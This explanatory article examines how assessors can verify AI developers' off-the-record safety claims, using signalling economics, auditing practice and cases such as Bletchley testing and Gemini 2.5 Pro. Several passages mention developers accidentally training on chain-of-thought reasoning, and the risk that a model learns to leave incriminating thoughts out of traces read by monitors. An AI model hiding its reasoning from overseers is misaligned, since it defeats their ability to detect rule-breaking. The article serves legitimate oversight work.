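# Checking AI developers' unrecorded safety claims

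## Unrecorded safety claims and how much they prove

An unrecorded safety claim is a statement that an AI developer makes to an outsider about its safety work but does not put on the public record. Developers publish a lot about how they test and guard their models, in safety policies and in the technical documents that accompany a release, but they say more in private. An employee may mention in a meeting that an internal review delayed a launch, or a company may answer a researcher's questions on condition that she keeps the answers confidential. People who grade, audit or regulate AI companies then have to decide how much to rely on these claims.

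An assessor is anyone outside the developer who judges its safety practices, such as a rater, an auditor, a regulator or an academic researcher. A self-report is the developer's statement about what it does or has done. Many self-reports are public, so anyone can later quote them back to the developer. An unrecorded claim is a self-report that the assessor cannot cite, or that has no agreed text, because the developer made it orally, off the record or in confidence.

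Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true, which is a narrower job than judging whether the practice it describes is any good. A developer might truthfully say that it spent two days testing whether a model could help with biological weapons. An assessor who confirms this has verified the claim, even if she thinks two days is far too short. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of AI companies. They list verifying claims and judging practices as separate jobs for auditors, and they think outsiders currently lack reliable ways to do either.

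### Off the record, on background and confidential

The phrases "off the record" and "on background" come from journalism, where they describe what a listener may do with a remark. Their meanings vary between newsrooms, and more so outside them, so it is safest to agree on the meaning before the conversation starts. In the usual sense, an assessor who hears something off the record may not publish it, even anonymously. On background, she may publish the substance but not the speaker's name, so she attributes the claim to "a person at the company". For confidentiality, the assessor signs a legal contract, usually a non-disclosure agreement, that specifies what she must protect and from whom.

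These differences affect what an assessor can verify. A confidential answer is often in writing, so she can compare it with next year's answer and confront the company if the two disagree, though she cannot show it to her readers. An off-the-record remark usually leaves no text to check if she remembers hearing about a finished project and the speaker later insists he was describing a plan. A background remark is published, but without the speaker's name.

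Brundage and colleagues point out that developers typically grant assessors access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If an assessment mentions no failed tests, for example, readers often cannot know whether there were none or a contract kept them out of the assessment.

### Five kinds of claim

Safety claims differ in what would make them true, so they need different kinds of evidence. Most claims developers make fall into five kinds. The examples below come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute sent written questions to nine companies and published the answers it received, so these examples are on the record, but the same statements would be unrecorded claims if made in a private conversation.

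- A process exists. Meta answered that it has a whistleblower and complaint policy for all its personnel, which it keeps private apart from a summary in its code of conduct. A copy of the policy would prove the claim.
- The developer followed the process. Google DeepMind answered that it has fully implemented everything its safety framework requires. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.) No single document could show this. An assessor would need traces of many separate decisions.
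- The developer spent resources. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a safety team of "10+" technical staff. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same question with lists of teams and no headcount. Payroll records would settle the number, though not what those people do all day.
- A test gave a result. OpenAI reported that its training process had accidentally graded some released models on their "chain of thought", the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. It added that it found no clear evidence that this had made the reasoning harder to monitor. Checking that takes the test data and the right versions of the models.
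- The developer will do something. Google DeepMind states that it "aims" to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public. Nobody can verify a promise on the day a company makes it. An assessor can check that the promise exists and, much later, whether the company kept it.

Speakers switch from one kind of claim to another without noticing. "We have a process for reviewing launches" sounds a lot like "we reviewed this launch", and without a written record the assessor may come away thinking they heard the stronger claim. Promises carry an extra risk, since a company can change its mind. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause development near agreed danger points, even though those pledges were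 public.

### The AI Safety Index and the limits of asking

For the Summer 2026 edition of the Index, a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied mostly on public material, which the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 3, 2026 and supplemented with a survey that it emailed to the companies on April 20. The survey had 35 questions according to the institute's account of its methods, but 34 according to the instructions to the companies. Five of the nine companies answered it (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai), while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

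Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told reporters that the turnout "shows that they care", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. He was comparing it with the earliest editions, when companies showed little interest. The turnout is less impressive compared with the previous edition, when Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, also counted five participants, out of the eight companies the Index then covered. In any case, companies' willingness to answer does not establish that their answers are true.

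The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also asked companies not to include confidential information in their survey responses, because it planned to publish them in full. Companies could skip any question they found difficult or inconvenient.

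Even so, outsiders can examine a published answer. One survey question was whether a company's released model was the same version that went through its final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in its documentation. In the comment box, it added that the summary model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called very minor, and it pointed to fuller reports such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anyone can see that the chosen option and the comment do not quite match, and can read the documents to check. If a Google DeepMind employee had only told an assessor in conversation that the company documents all its changes, outsiders would not have seen this discrepancy.

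### What a bare statement is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a developer carried out a safety review before a launch, and the developer claims that it did. The rule is:

P(review | claim) = P(claim | review) × P(review) ÷ [P(claim | review) × P(review) + P(claim | no review) × P(no review)]

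The vertical bar means "given". P(review) is the prior, which is how likely the assessor thought the review was before hearing the claim. The other two inputs are the chance that a developer that did the review would say so and the chance that a developer that skipped it would say it did the review anyway.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the assessor's prior that a developer did the review is 70%. A developer that did the review says so 95% of the time, on or off the record. One that did not still claims it did 80% of the time off the record, but only 30% of the time in a signed statement. Of 1,000 such developers, 700 did the review, and 665 of them say so. The other 300 did not, but 240 of them make the same claim off the record, so about 73% of the 905 off-the-record claims are true. If the developers have to sign, only 90 make the false claim, and about 88% of the 755 signed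 statements are true.

| | Off the record | Signed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer did the review: chance that it says so | 95% | 95% |
| Developer skipped the review: chance that it says so | 80% | 30% |
| Assessor's belief if it says so | 73% | 88% |
| Assessor's belief if it does not say so | 37% | 14% |

So the private assurance moved her estimate by about three points. The 95% figure is the same in both columns, so all of the difference comes from what a developer with something to hide would say. When people hear a private assurance, it is more useful for them to ask what they would have heard if the claim were false than to ask, as they tend to, whether the speaker seems honest. If they would have heard much the same thing, they have learned almost nothing. A signed statement is stronger evidence in the example because the signer faces penalties if it proves false, which deters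 some developers that would bluff in conversation.

The prior also matters a great deal. For a developer that starts at 30%, the off-the-record assurance raises belief to 34% and the signed statement raises it to 58%. Repetition helps less than it seems it should. Three employees who independently gave the assurance off the record would raise the 70% prior to about 80%. If all three had sat through the same internal briefing, their assurances would count for little more than one.

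The rate of false assurances would be hard to measure, because any count would miss the ones nobody discovered. But economists have worked out when the rate should be high and when it should be low.

### Messages that cost nothing

The basic model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a fact that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" when, whether true or false, it affects payoffs only through the receiver's action.

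*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant, Sally, to show when a claim made without proof is informative. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm has one demanding job and one easy job. In the first version, Sally enjoys only the job that suits her ability, so she tells the truth and the firm believes her. In the second, the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so her claim carries no information. A developer that wants a good grade is like Sally in the second version, because it would like the assessor to think it did a safety review whether or not it did.

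Most real cases lie in between, and there a vague report can be credible when a precise one is not. Suppose the thoroughness of a review runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants the assessor to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. She can't rely on a precise figure, because if she subtracts 0.1 from whatever she hears, the developer adds another 0.1, and so on. Now suppose the developer can say only "weak" (below 0.3) or "sound" (above 0.3). The assessor's best estimates are then 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at 0.25 would like her to believe 0.35. Saying "sound" would exaggerate too much, since 0.65 is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so the developer truthfully says "weak".

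The line between the two words falls at 0.5 − 2b, where b is the size of the bias. When b reaches 0.25, the line is at zero, so every developer says "sound" and the assessor learns nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved the general pattern: the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. An assessor should therefore expect vague statements ("we take internal deployment seriously") even from people who are not lying, and asking them in conversation to be more precise will not by itself produce precision she can trust.

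MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* describe the model's two extreme cases. Talk can reveal everything when the two sides want exactly the same thing, and it reveals nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss. The same developer can be near either extreme, depending on who is asking and why. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, non-public details of how its monitoring works, so that testers could find weaknesses more easily. A developer that wants outsiders to break its safeguards before criminals do has strong reason to describe those safeguards accurately, but much less reason to be accurate with someone who is about to publish a grade.

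### Silence when proof is cheap

All of this assumes that nobody can check the message. In 1981 two economists studied the opposite case, where a speaker can stay silent or be vague but cannot get away with a lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyer can count the apples after the sale. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they hear, so even a seller with few apples gains by stating the true number.

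Grossman also remarks that when checking is free, a seller who will not guarantee a statement might as well have said nothing. Suppose a safety review produced a dated report that the developer could show an assessor in five minutes, but the developer offers a spoken assurance instead. On this reasoning, the assurance adds nothing, and the failure to show the report counts against the developer. Grossman's argument requires a claim precise enough to check. He gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague. Developers' claims of "robust" testing are too vague for the same reason.

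Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer does best to be extremely sceptical, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom stated that this requires communication to cost nothing and the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. He then supposed that the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An assessor who has one afternoon to read documents the developer chose is in much the same position as this buyer.

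*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and checkable disclosure as two extremes of a continuum. A signed statement falls somewhere between them, because it can be false but lying has consequences for the signer.

### What legitimate secrecy does to the argument

Unlike the apple seller, who loses nothing by stating the number, an AI developer may lose a lot by disclosing details. A full account of how it guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would help a thief steal them, and details of a training method would help a rival. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny of AI companies, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential.

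Accounting researchers have studied what a firm's silence reveals when disclosure has a cost. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as anything whose release would reduce the firm's future cash flows, and uses this idea to explain why managers disclose selectively even when they could prove what they say. *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides by Zhu on an early model of the problem, explains that when disclosure has a cost, a listener cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or withholding good news that would be too costly to reveal.

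In the invented example, suppose that cautious lawyers stop many honest developers from signing, so that one that did the review signs only 60% of the time instead of 95%. A signature now raises the assessor's belief from 70% to 82%, rather than to 88%. The effect of a refusal changes much more, since it now lowers her belief only to 57%, rather than to 14%. When honest developers have good reasons not to sign, a refusal also counts less against developers that skipped the review.

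The Future of Life Institute reports that companies' control over what they disclose makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It could not assess spending on protecting model weights at all, because companies rarely publish it. A developer may also stay silent because it never wrote the information down. Milgrom suggested assuming that the buyer does not know how much data the salesman holds. If she cannot be sure that he has anything to disclose, she can no longer read his silence as concealment.

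Still, the need for secrecy does not excuse every refusal to disclose. The harm from disclosure depends on who receives the information, and most of the harms that developers cite come from publication. Companies in other industries routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms, as Brundage and colleagues note. It is sensible for a developer not to publish its security plan, but it needs a better reason to withhold the plan from a single assessor who has offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the assessor is entitled to ask for that reason. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but has not published it because the field is developing rapidly and much remains uncertain. This reason is weak because, even if true, it does not identify any harm that publication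 would do.

### Candour in long relationships

An assessor who has dealt with the same people for years still has good reason to give some weight to the word of those who have never misled her. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, shows that when a listener is unsure of a speaker's motives, the speaker benefits from building a reputation by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, study a speaker who is credible now because he wants to be believed in the future. Ordinary decency is also some reason for trust. Farrell and Rabin observe that people do not seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should, though they add that people do not question one another's statements as much either.

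Unrecorded conversations are most useful when they reveal bad news. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests were finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, and the institute's AI Safety Index criticised it for this. A company that had finished the tests first would be unlikely to say it hadn't, so by Bayes' rule an admission of this kind is much stronger evidence than an assurance. OpenAI made this admission in print, but many employees would make one like it only off the record, and an assessor who refuses all unrecorded conversations will not hear it.

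The case is weaker for favourable claims. Sobel also describes when someone gains by using a good reputation to mislead. A contact who has been accurate about small things for years is most tempted to mislead when a great deal depends on a single answer, which is also when the assessor most wants to rely on him. Her threat to stop listening if she catches him may not be credible, either. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) examines long advisory relationships in which the two sides can renegotiate after a lie. If both would gain by continuing the relationship, the adviser has little to fear from being caught. An assessor who depends on a developer for access has a similar reason to continue.

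Reputation also depends on feedback. In Best and Quigley's model, at the end of each round the listeners get a noisy signal of what the speaker knew. Claims about a release date or a published test score produce that signal by themselves, but claims about internal reviews seldom do. An assessor who hears every spring that the reviews took place, and never learns whether they did, cannot tell whether her contact would say so 80% or 95% of the time if they had not. If the figure is 95%, his assurance leaves her confidence at 70%, where it started.

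## Turning a private statement into one that can be checked

An assessor who hears a private claim should first get the developer to agree in writing on what the claim is, so that she has something definite to verify.

### Agreeing the terms first

"Off the record" can mean different things, so before the meeting the assessor should ask whether she may take notes, send the speaker a written summary to correct, and ask other people at the company to confirm what he said. She should also ask what she may publish. If he allows none of this, she can still go to the meeting, but it will give her little more than leads to follow.

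The terms should be in writing too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about the evaluation. METR had an "informal understanding" that the staff would check only for confidential material and leave its conclusions about risk alone, and it says the review changed none of those conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. In a dispute, METR would have had only its memory of the understanding to cite against the contract.

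### Restating the claim

Suppose an employee tells the assessor, "Safety held up the spring launch." The remark is reassuring, and almost nothing could refute it. "Safety" might mean a team, a failed test or a general mood of caution, and the delay might have lasted an afternoon. A checkable version needs an actor, a date, a scope and a result that would prove it false. She might write:

> In March 2026 the company's deployment committee postponed the public release of Model X from 10 March to 24 March, because the company had not finished testing whether the model could assist cyberattacks. This statement is false if the company had not already set 10 March as the release date, if someone other than the committee postponed the release, or if the release would have been delayed to 24 March anyway.

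The second sentence is the hard one to write. The company can't have delayed the launch if it never had a firm date, and it may have had no choice if it was also short of servers that month. The words "public release" also matter because employees might have been using the model since January. After splitting the remark up like this, the assessor may find that the speaker is sure of the dates but only guessing at the reason.

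If she cannot think of a result that would disprove the claim, she can ask the speaker what she would find in the company's records if he were wrong. If he doesn't know either, the claim is probably an opinion ("our testing is rigorous") and she should leave it out of her evidence. A promise needs a deadline, and a claim that the company always follows a process needs a count, such as "all six releases between January and June", so that one exception refutes it.

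A precise claim is useful because someone with access to the right records could show that it is false, though precision doesn't make the speaker more honest.

### Sending it back

The assessor then sends the text to the speaker, preferably the same day, and asks him to correct it. He might reply that the committee only recommended the delay and the head of product made the decision, which gives her a slightly different claim that is more likely to be true. Or he might replace "postponed the public release" with "took safety into account when choosing the timing". In that case he has withdrawn the claim, and she should keep both drafts. If he doesn't reply, she should record the claim as unconfirmed.

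It helps to say explicitly that she is asking for corrections, not permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally, METR sent the companies a draft one week before planned publication. It told them that this was a notice, not a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy in response to their comments.

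### Asking for a signature

The employee who made the remark is often the wrong person to vouch for it, because he may lack the authority or may have heard it second-hand. To avoid this problem, financial auditors ask for written representations, signed statements in which a company's managers assert specific facts. Australia's standard, AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018), follows the international one and requires auditors to ask managers who are responsible for the accounts and know the facts, often the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The British version, FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580 (October 2009)* (2009), adds that the most critical representations should come from those who oversee the managers, such as the board.

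The managers date the letter as close as possible to the auditor's report, and never after it, so that it covers any recent changes. They address it to the auditor, so she has a record but the public does not. They must also state that they have given her all the relevant information they agreed to provide. Auditors need this statement because they cannot tell from the documents alone that nothing is missing, and an AI assessor needs it for the same reason.

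Managers may think harder about a statement when they have to put it in writing, according to the AUASB. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, notes that writing also reduces misunderstandings. A signed letter settles who is responsible if the statement proves false. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor whose client refuses to sign cannot give a clean opinion and will ordinarily give no opinion or resign. She must also consider whether she can still believe the managers' other statements.

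Even so, the AUASB's standard does not allow auditors to rely on the letter alone. Written representations are necessary evidence, but even a reliable letter does not reduce the other checks an auditor has to do. One reason is that managers who would falsify the accounts would probably also sign a false letter about them.

The other reason is that honest managers can be wrong. OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally graded chains of thought, against its own policy, and discovered this only afterwards. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Before these discoveries, a manager at either company could have signed a false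 statement on the subject in good faith. Auditors may accept a letter that managers sign "to the best of our knowledge and belief", but they can also ask the managers to confirm that they made proper enquiries first. An AI assessor should also ask what those enquiries were.

Representations about plans need different checks. The AUASB suggests looking at whether the company carried out its earlier plans, why it chose this one, whether it can carry it out, and whether anything else the auditor has seen contradicts it. An assessor can ask the same questions about a developer's promise to pause or to share a model.

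AI assessors have started to collect something similar. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later explained that the public report left out the checklist's specific language. Readers therefore know that OpenAI gave METR some assurances, but they cannot tell exactly what actions by OpenAI would make those assurances false. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire.

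An AI assessor lacks the auditor's main sanction, though, which is to withhold an opinion that listed companies need by law. An AI developer can usually manage without an assessor's approval. If the developer refuses to sign the statement, the assessor can only report the refusal and lower her confidence in the claim.

### Agreeing what to publish

Before the manager signs, the assessor should agree with the developer on what she may publish. Otherwise the developer can give her an impressive letter and then forbid her to mention it. She might get permission to print the claim in full, to print its substance without confidential details, or to say only that the developer made a signed statement on the subject. If the developer refuses even that, a sensible rule is that the claim cannot improve the developer's published grade, since nobody else could challenge it. She should tell the developer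 about this rule at the start.

The terms also affect what readers can infer. In the 2026 pilot, METR let companies decide which of their non-public facts it could disclose but gave them no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. It also let any company leave before approving any disclosures, so a company that disliked its private results could have dropped out without the public learning that it had taken part.

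### The Bletchley undertaking on testing

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. In his closing speech, Prime Minister Sunak (2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*) announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and AI companies would cooperate on safety tests of new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models.

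The published text is weaker. UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, says that ten named companies and a group of governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. It also says that testing should happen both before and after deployment, but no company commits in it to handing over any model by any date. The press release, UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), described a plan that governments and companies had agreed. It quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both welcomed Britain's new testing institute but did not promise it access to anything. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether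 the agreement was voluntary or binding. If individual companies accepted more specific terms, nobody published them.

The dispute began the following spring. The AI Safety Newsletter, citing Politico, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Critics concluded that the companies had broken their word.

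They had some grounds for this. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the agreement at an event the companies attended, and their comments to reporters did not dispute that it existed. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley". But the same report says the companies agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations", which a company could do after release. Sunak also had reason to make his summit sound successful, and the companies had reason not to contradict him in public. An AI policy researcher reported hearing privately, from people at the institute and at one of the companies, that Politico was wrong and that other developers were sharing models as well. They said they could not elaborate because unreleased models are secret.

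The companies probably gave some oral assurance about testing before release. But we can't show that any of them broke a specific promise, because nobody can produce one. A single signed sentence would have made the assurance checkable: "From 1 January 2024, we will give the institute access to each new flagship model at least 14 days before the public can use it." Anyone could then have compared the date the institute got access to each model with the date of its public release. If a company had declined to sign, the government would have known in November that it had no commitment from that company, instead of arguing about it in the spring.

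### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing date

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google pledged to assess the risks of its models before deploying them and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. When Fortune asked about this, a spokesperson said the company had done "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations, but did not answer whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The model card appeared on 16 April with no mention of outside testing, according to a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI. An update on 28 April mentioned external testers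 but did not name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul pledges. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a Google spokesperson's reply that every model undergoes strict safety checks during development, some of them by "UK AISI [the AI Security Institute] and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 "is no exception". Most readers would take this to mean that the institute had tested the model before its public release, especially as Google had given the institute earlier Gemini models. But Google told TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March release.

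The reply may still have been literally true. Google had called the March version "experimental", and by that reasoning the "development process" continued while hundreds of millions of people could use the model for free. The parliamentarians had spotted this problem, and in their letter they asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to name its testers, and to give exact testing dates.

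An assessor who received the same reply could ask Google to complete one sentence: "The institute first had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro on [date], and the public first had access on 25 March 2025." Whether Google filled in the date or refused, she would learn more than she did from the original reply. She would need the same sentence for each of the other testers. Google named three of them to TIME (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis), but the article gives no dates for their work.

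### Anthropic and the frontier

The third case concerns a promise that Anthropic may never have made. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, some people who followed it were surprised that it was competing for first place. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described a long conversation with Amodei from late October 2022. Gwern had understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for a rival to move ahead before catching up.

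Anthropic staff remembered no such commitment. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, said he had tried to understand the company's strategy before he joined and had never got this impression. The strategy seemed to him "more amorphous", a matter of thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. He said it had since become more definite because Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023 that ties the pace of development to its safety measures. According to one critic's account of a conversation at a social event, other employees said holding back might have been the company's general priority a couple of years earlier but was never an explicit policy. Critics answered that the framework was compatible with either approach and that Anthropic had never announced a change.

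Two similar recollections are fair evidence that Amodei said something like this. Hubinger's reply is weaker evidence against it, because he was describing his own impression, not what Amodei told Moskovitz or Gwern. But the employees' account could also be true. A chief executive who speaks warmly about his current priorities can easily leave a sympathetic listener thinking he has heard a commitment. Or Amodei may have held a firm policy in 2022 and changed his mind, or chosen words that would reassure people without binding the company. Without a written record from the time, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

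The recollections also describe two different promises. If Anthropic had agreed to release only its second-best models, releasing its best one would break the promise, whatever its test scores. A promise not to "meaningfully advance" the frontier would be broken only if the advance counted as meaningful. Some defenders argued that Claude 3 hadn't advanced the frontier much because it was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4, which was by then a year old.

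Moskovitz could have avoided most of this with a short email: "I understood you to say that until the end of 2024 Anthropic will not release a model that beats every other company's public models on these five tests. Is that right?" Amodei might well have answered that he intended this at present but was not committing to it. That would have been less reassuring, but Moskovitz would have known that he did not have a commitment.

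### Whether keeping a record makes developers say less

The obvious objection is that people talk more freely when nobody is writing anything down. If the assessor asks for a signature, lawyers will get involved, and she may get a few bland sentences instead of an hour of frank conversation. METR, which has more experience of this than most, thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol drew on internal incidents that OpenAI had described to it.

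A statement can be recorded without being published. An auditor keeps a representation letter in her files, and OpenAI has given METR written answers under a confidentiality agreement. However, the companies in METR's pilot had generous terms that let them leave silently and withhold details. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. The pilot shows that developers will disclose a good deal when they control much of what happens next, but we don't yet know whether they would do so on stricter terms.

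The assessor can also choose when to insist on a record, since she needs one mainly for claims that would count in the developer's favour. In the earlier worked example, an off-the-record assurance raised her confidence in a safety review only from 70% to 73%, so she loses little if her contact stops offering such assurances. Admissions are more useful. She can leave them off the record and use them to decide what to look into, if her agreement with the speaker allows it.

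A developer that did the work will still look worse than it deserves if its lawyers are too nervous to let it sign, and a small company may not have anyone with the time to check and sign a dozen statements. The assessor can reduce these problems by asking for signatures on only the two or three claims that would change her verdict, and by accepting a narrow statement from the engineer who ran the tests when the chief executive will not sign a broad one.

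## Structured access to models, systems and staff

To check a developer's claim, even a precise, signed one, an assessor needs evidence that the developer did not write for her, and most of that evidence is secret. Under structured access, the developer lets her use its models, read its records or question its staff on agreed terms that protect its secrets. Each kind of access tests only some kinds of claim, so she can have a great deal of access and still be unable to check the claim she cares about.

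### What each kind of access can test

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) defines degrees of access to a model by how much of it an outsider can see. With black-box access, the assessor sends the model questions and reads its answers, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights. An intermediate arrangement lets the assessor run any analysis on the model but not copy it.

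Black-box testing can disprove a safety claim, so Tlaie and Farrell undersell it when they complain that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. If a model writes a working cyberattack for an assessor, she has refuted the claim that it can't. But if the model doesn't produce one, she cannot tell whether it lacks the ability, has learned to refuse, or has a filter that blocked her request. To find out, she needs a version with the safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers do not get.

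She may also need the model's chain of thought, which some developers hide from customers. It can show whether a model knew that it was breaking a rule. But to rely on it, she has to accept another claim, that training has not taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out. She should check that claim too, because OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that they had accidentally graded chains of thought during training.

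Access to the model does not help with claims about what the company did. In the earlier example, a committee postponed the launch of Model X from 10 March to 24 March. An assessor could have the complete weights of Model X and learn nothing about the committee. She would need logs of which tests ran and when, records of how the company used its computing power, the minutes of the meeting, or a conversation with someone who was there.

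When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Only the documents existed before METR asked. The answers and interviews were self-reports, though an interviewer can ask follow-up questions and learn which documents to request next. An employee whose manager arranged the interview will probably be more guarded than an insider who approaches the assessor privately.

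| Access | A claim it can test | What the assessor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the public model | The model refuses certain requests | That the company tested this before release |
| A version without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability | That it is otherwise the same as the public model |
| Reasoning traces | The model did not knowingly break a rule | That training has not distorted the reasoning |
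| Internal models | Unreleased models are no more dangerous than public ones | That the company has shown her all of them |
| Logs and computing records | A test ran on a certain date | That the records are complete and unaltered |
| Staff interviews | Employees follow a process in practice | That they are candid and well informed |
| Reading documents on site | A committee made a certain decision | That nobody has removed anything from the file |

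The most direct way to check a claim about test results is to run the test again. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that a rerun may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and that this is often difficult to achieve. Models also vary in their answers, so two honestly reported runs can give different scores. Assessors therefore tend to repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.

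The forum uses "confirmation" for both rerunning tests and reviewing whether a test measures the right thing. Only the rerun verifies a claim, because a review judges the company's practice, for example by asking whether a biology quiz is a good measure of the ability to make a weapon.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an assessment often cannot tell how much the assessor saw. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state this, and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for doing so. A higher level means the auditor has more reason to be confident in her conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company.

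| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as its authors estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with reasoning traces and with filters on or off; a few internal documents; written representations | Private tests for dangerous abilities; document review; interviews about governance | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of logs; computing and decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests; comparing policy with practice; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
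| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models in full; training data; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; short-notice inspections of buildings | Several independent teams; checks on the hardware itself; bounties for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

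At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company tells her about itself. She could catch a model that helps with cyberattacks under ordinary testing, or a document that plainly contradicts a published policy, but not a training run the company didn't disclose. The written representations described earlier matter most at this level, because she has little other evidence for claims about how the company trained the model.

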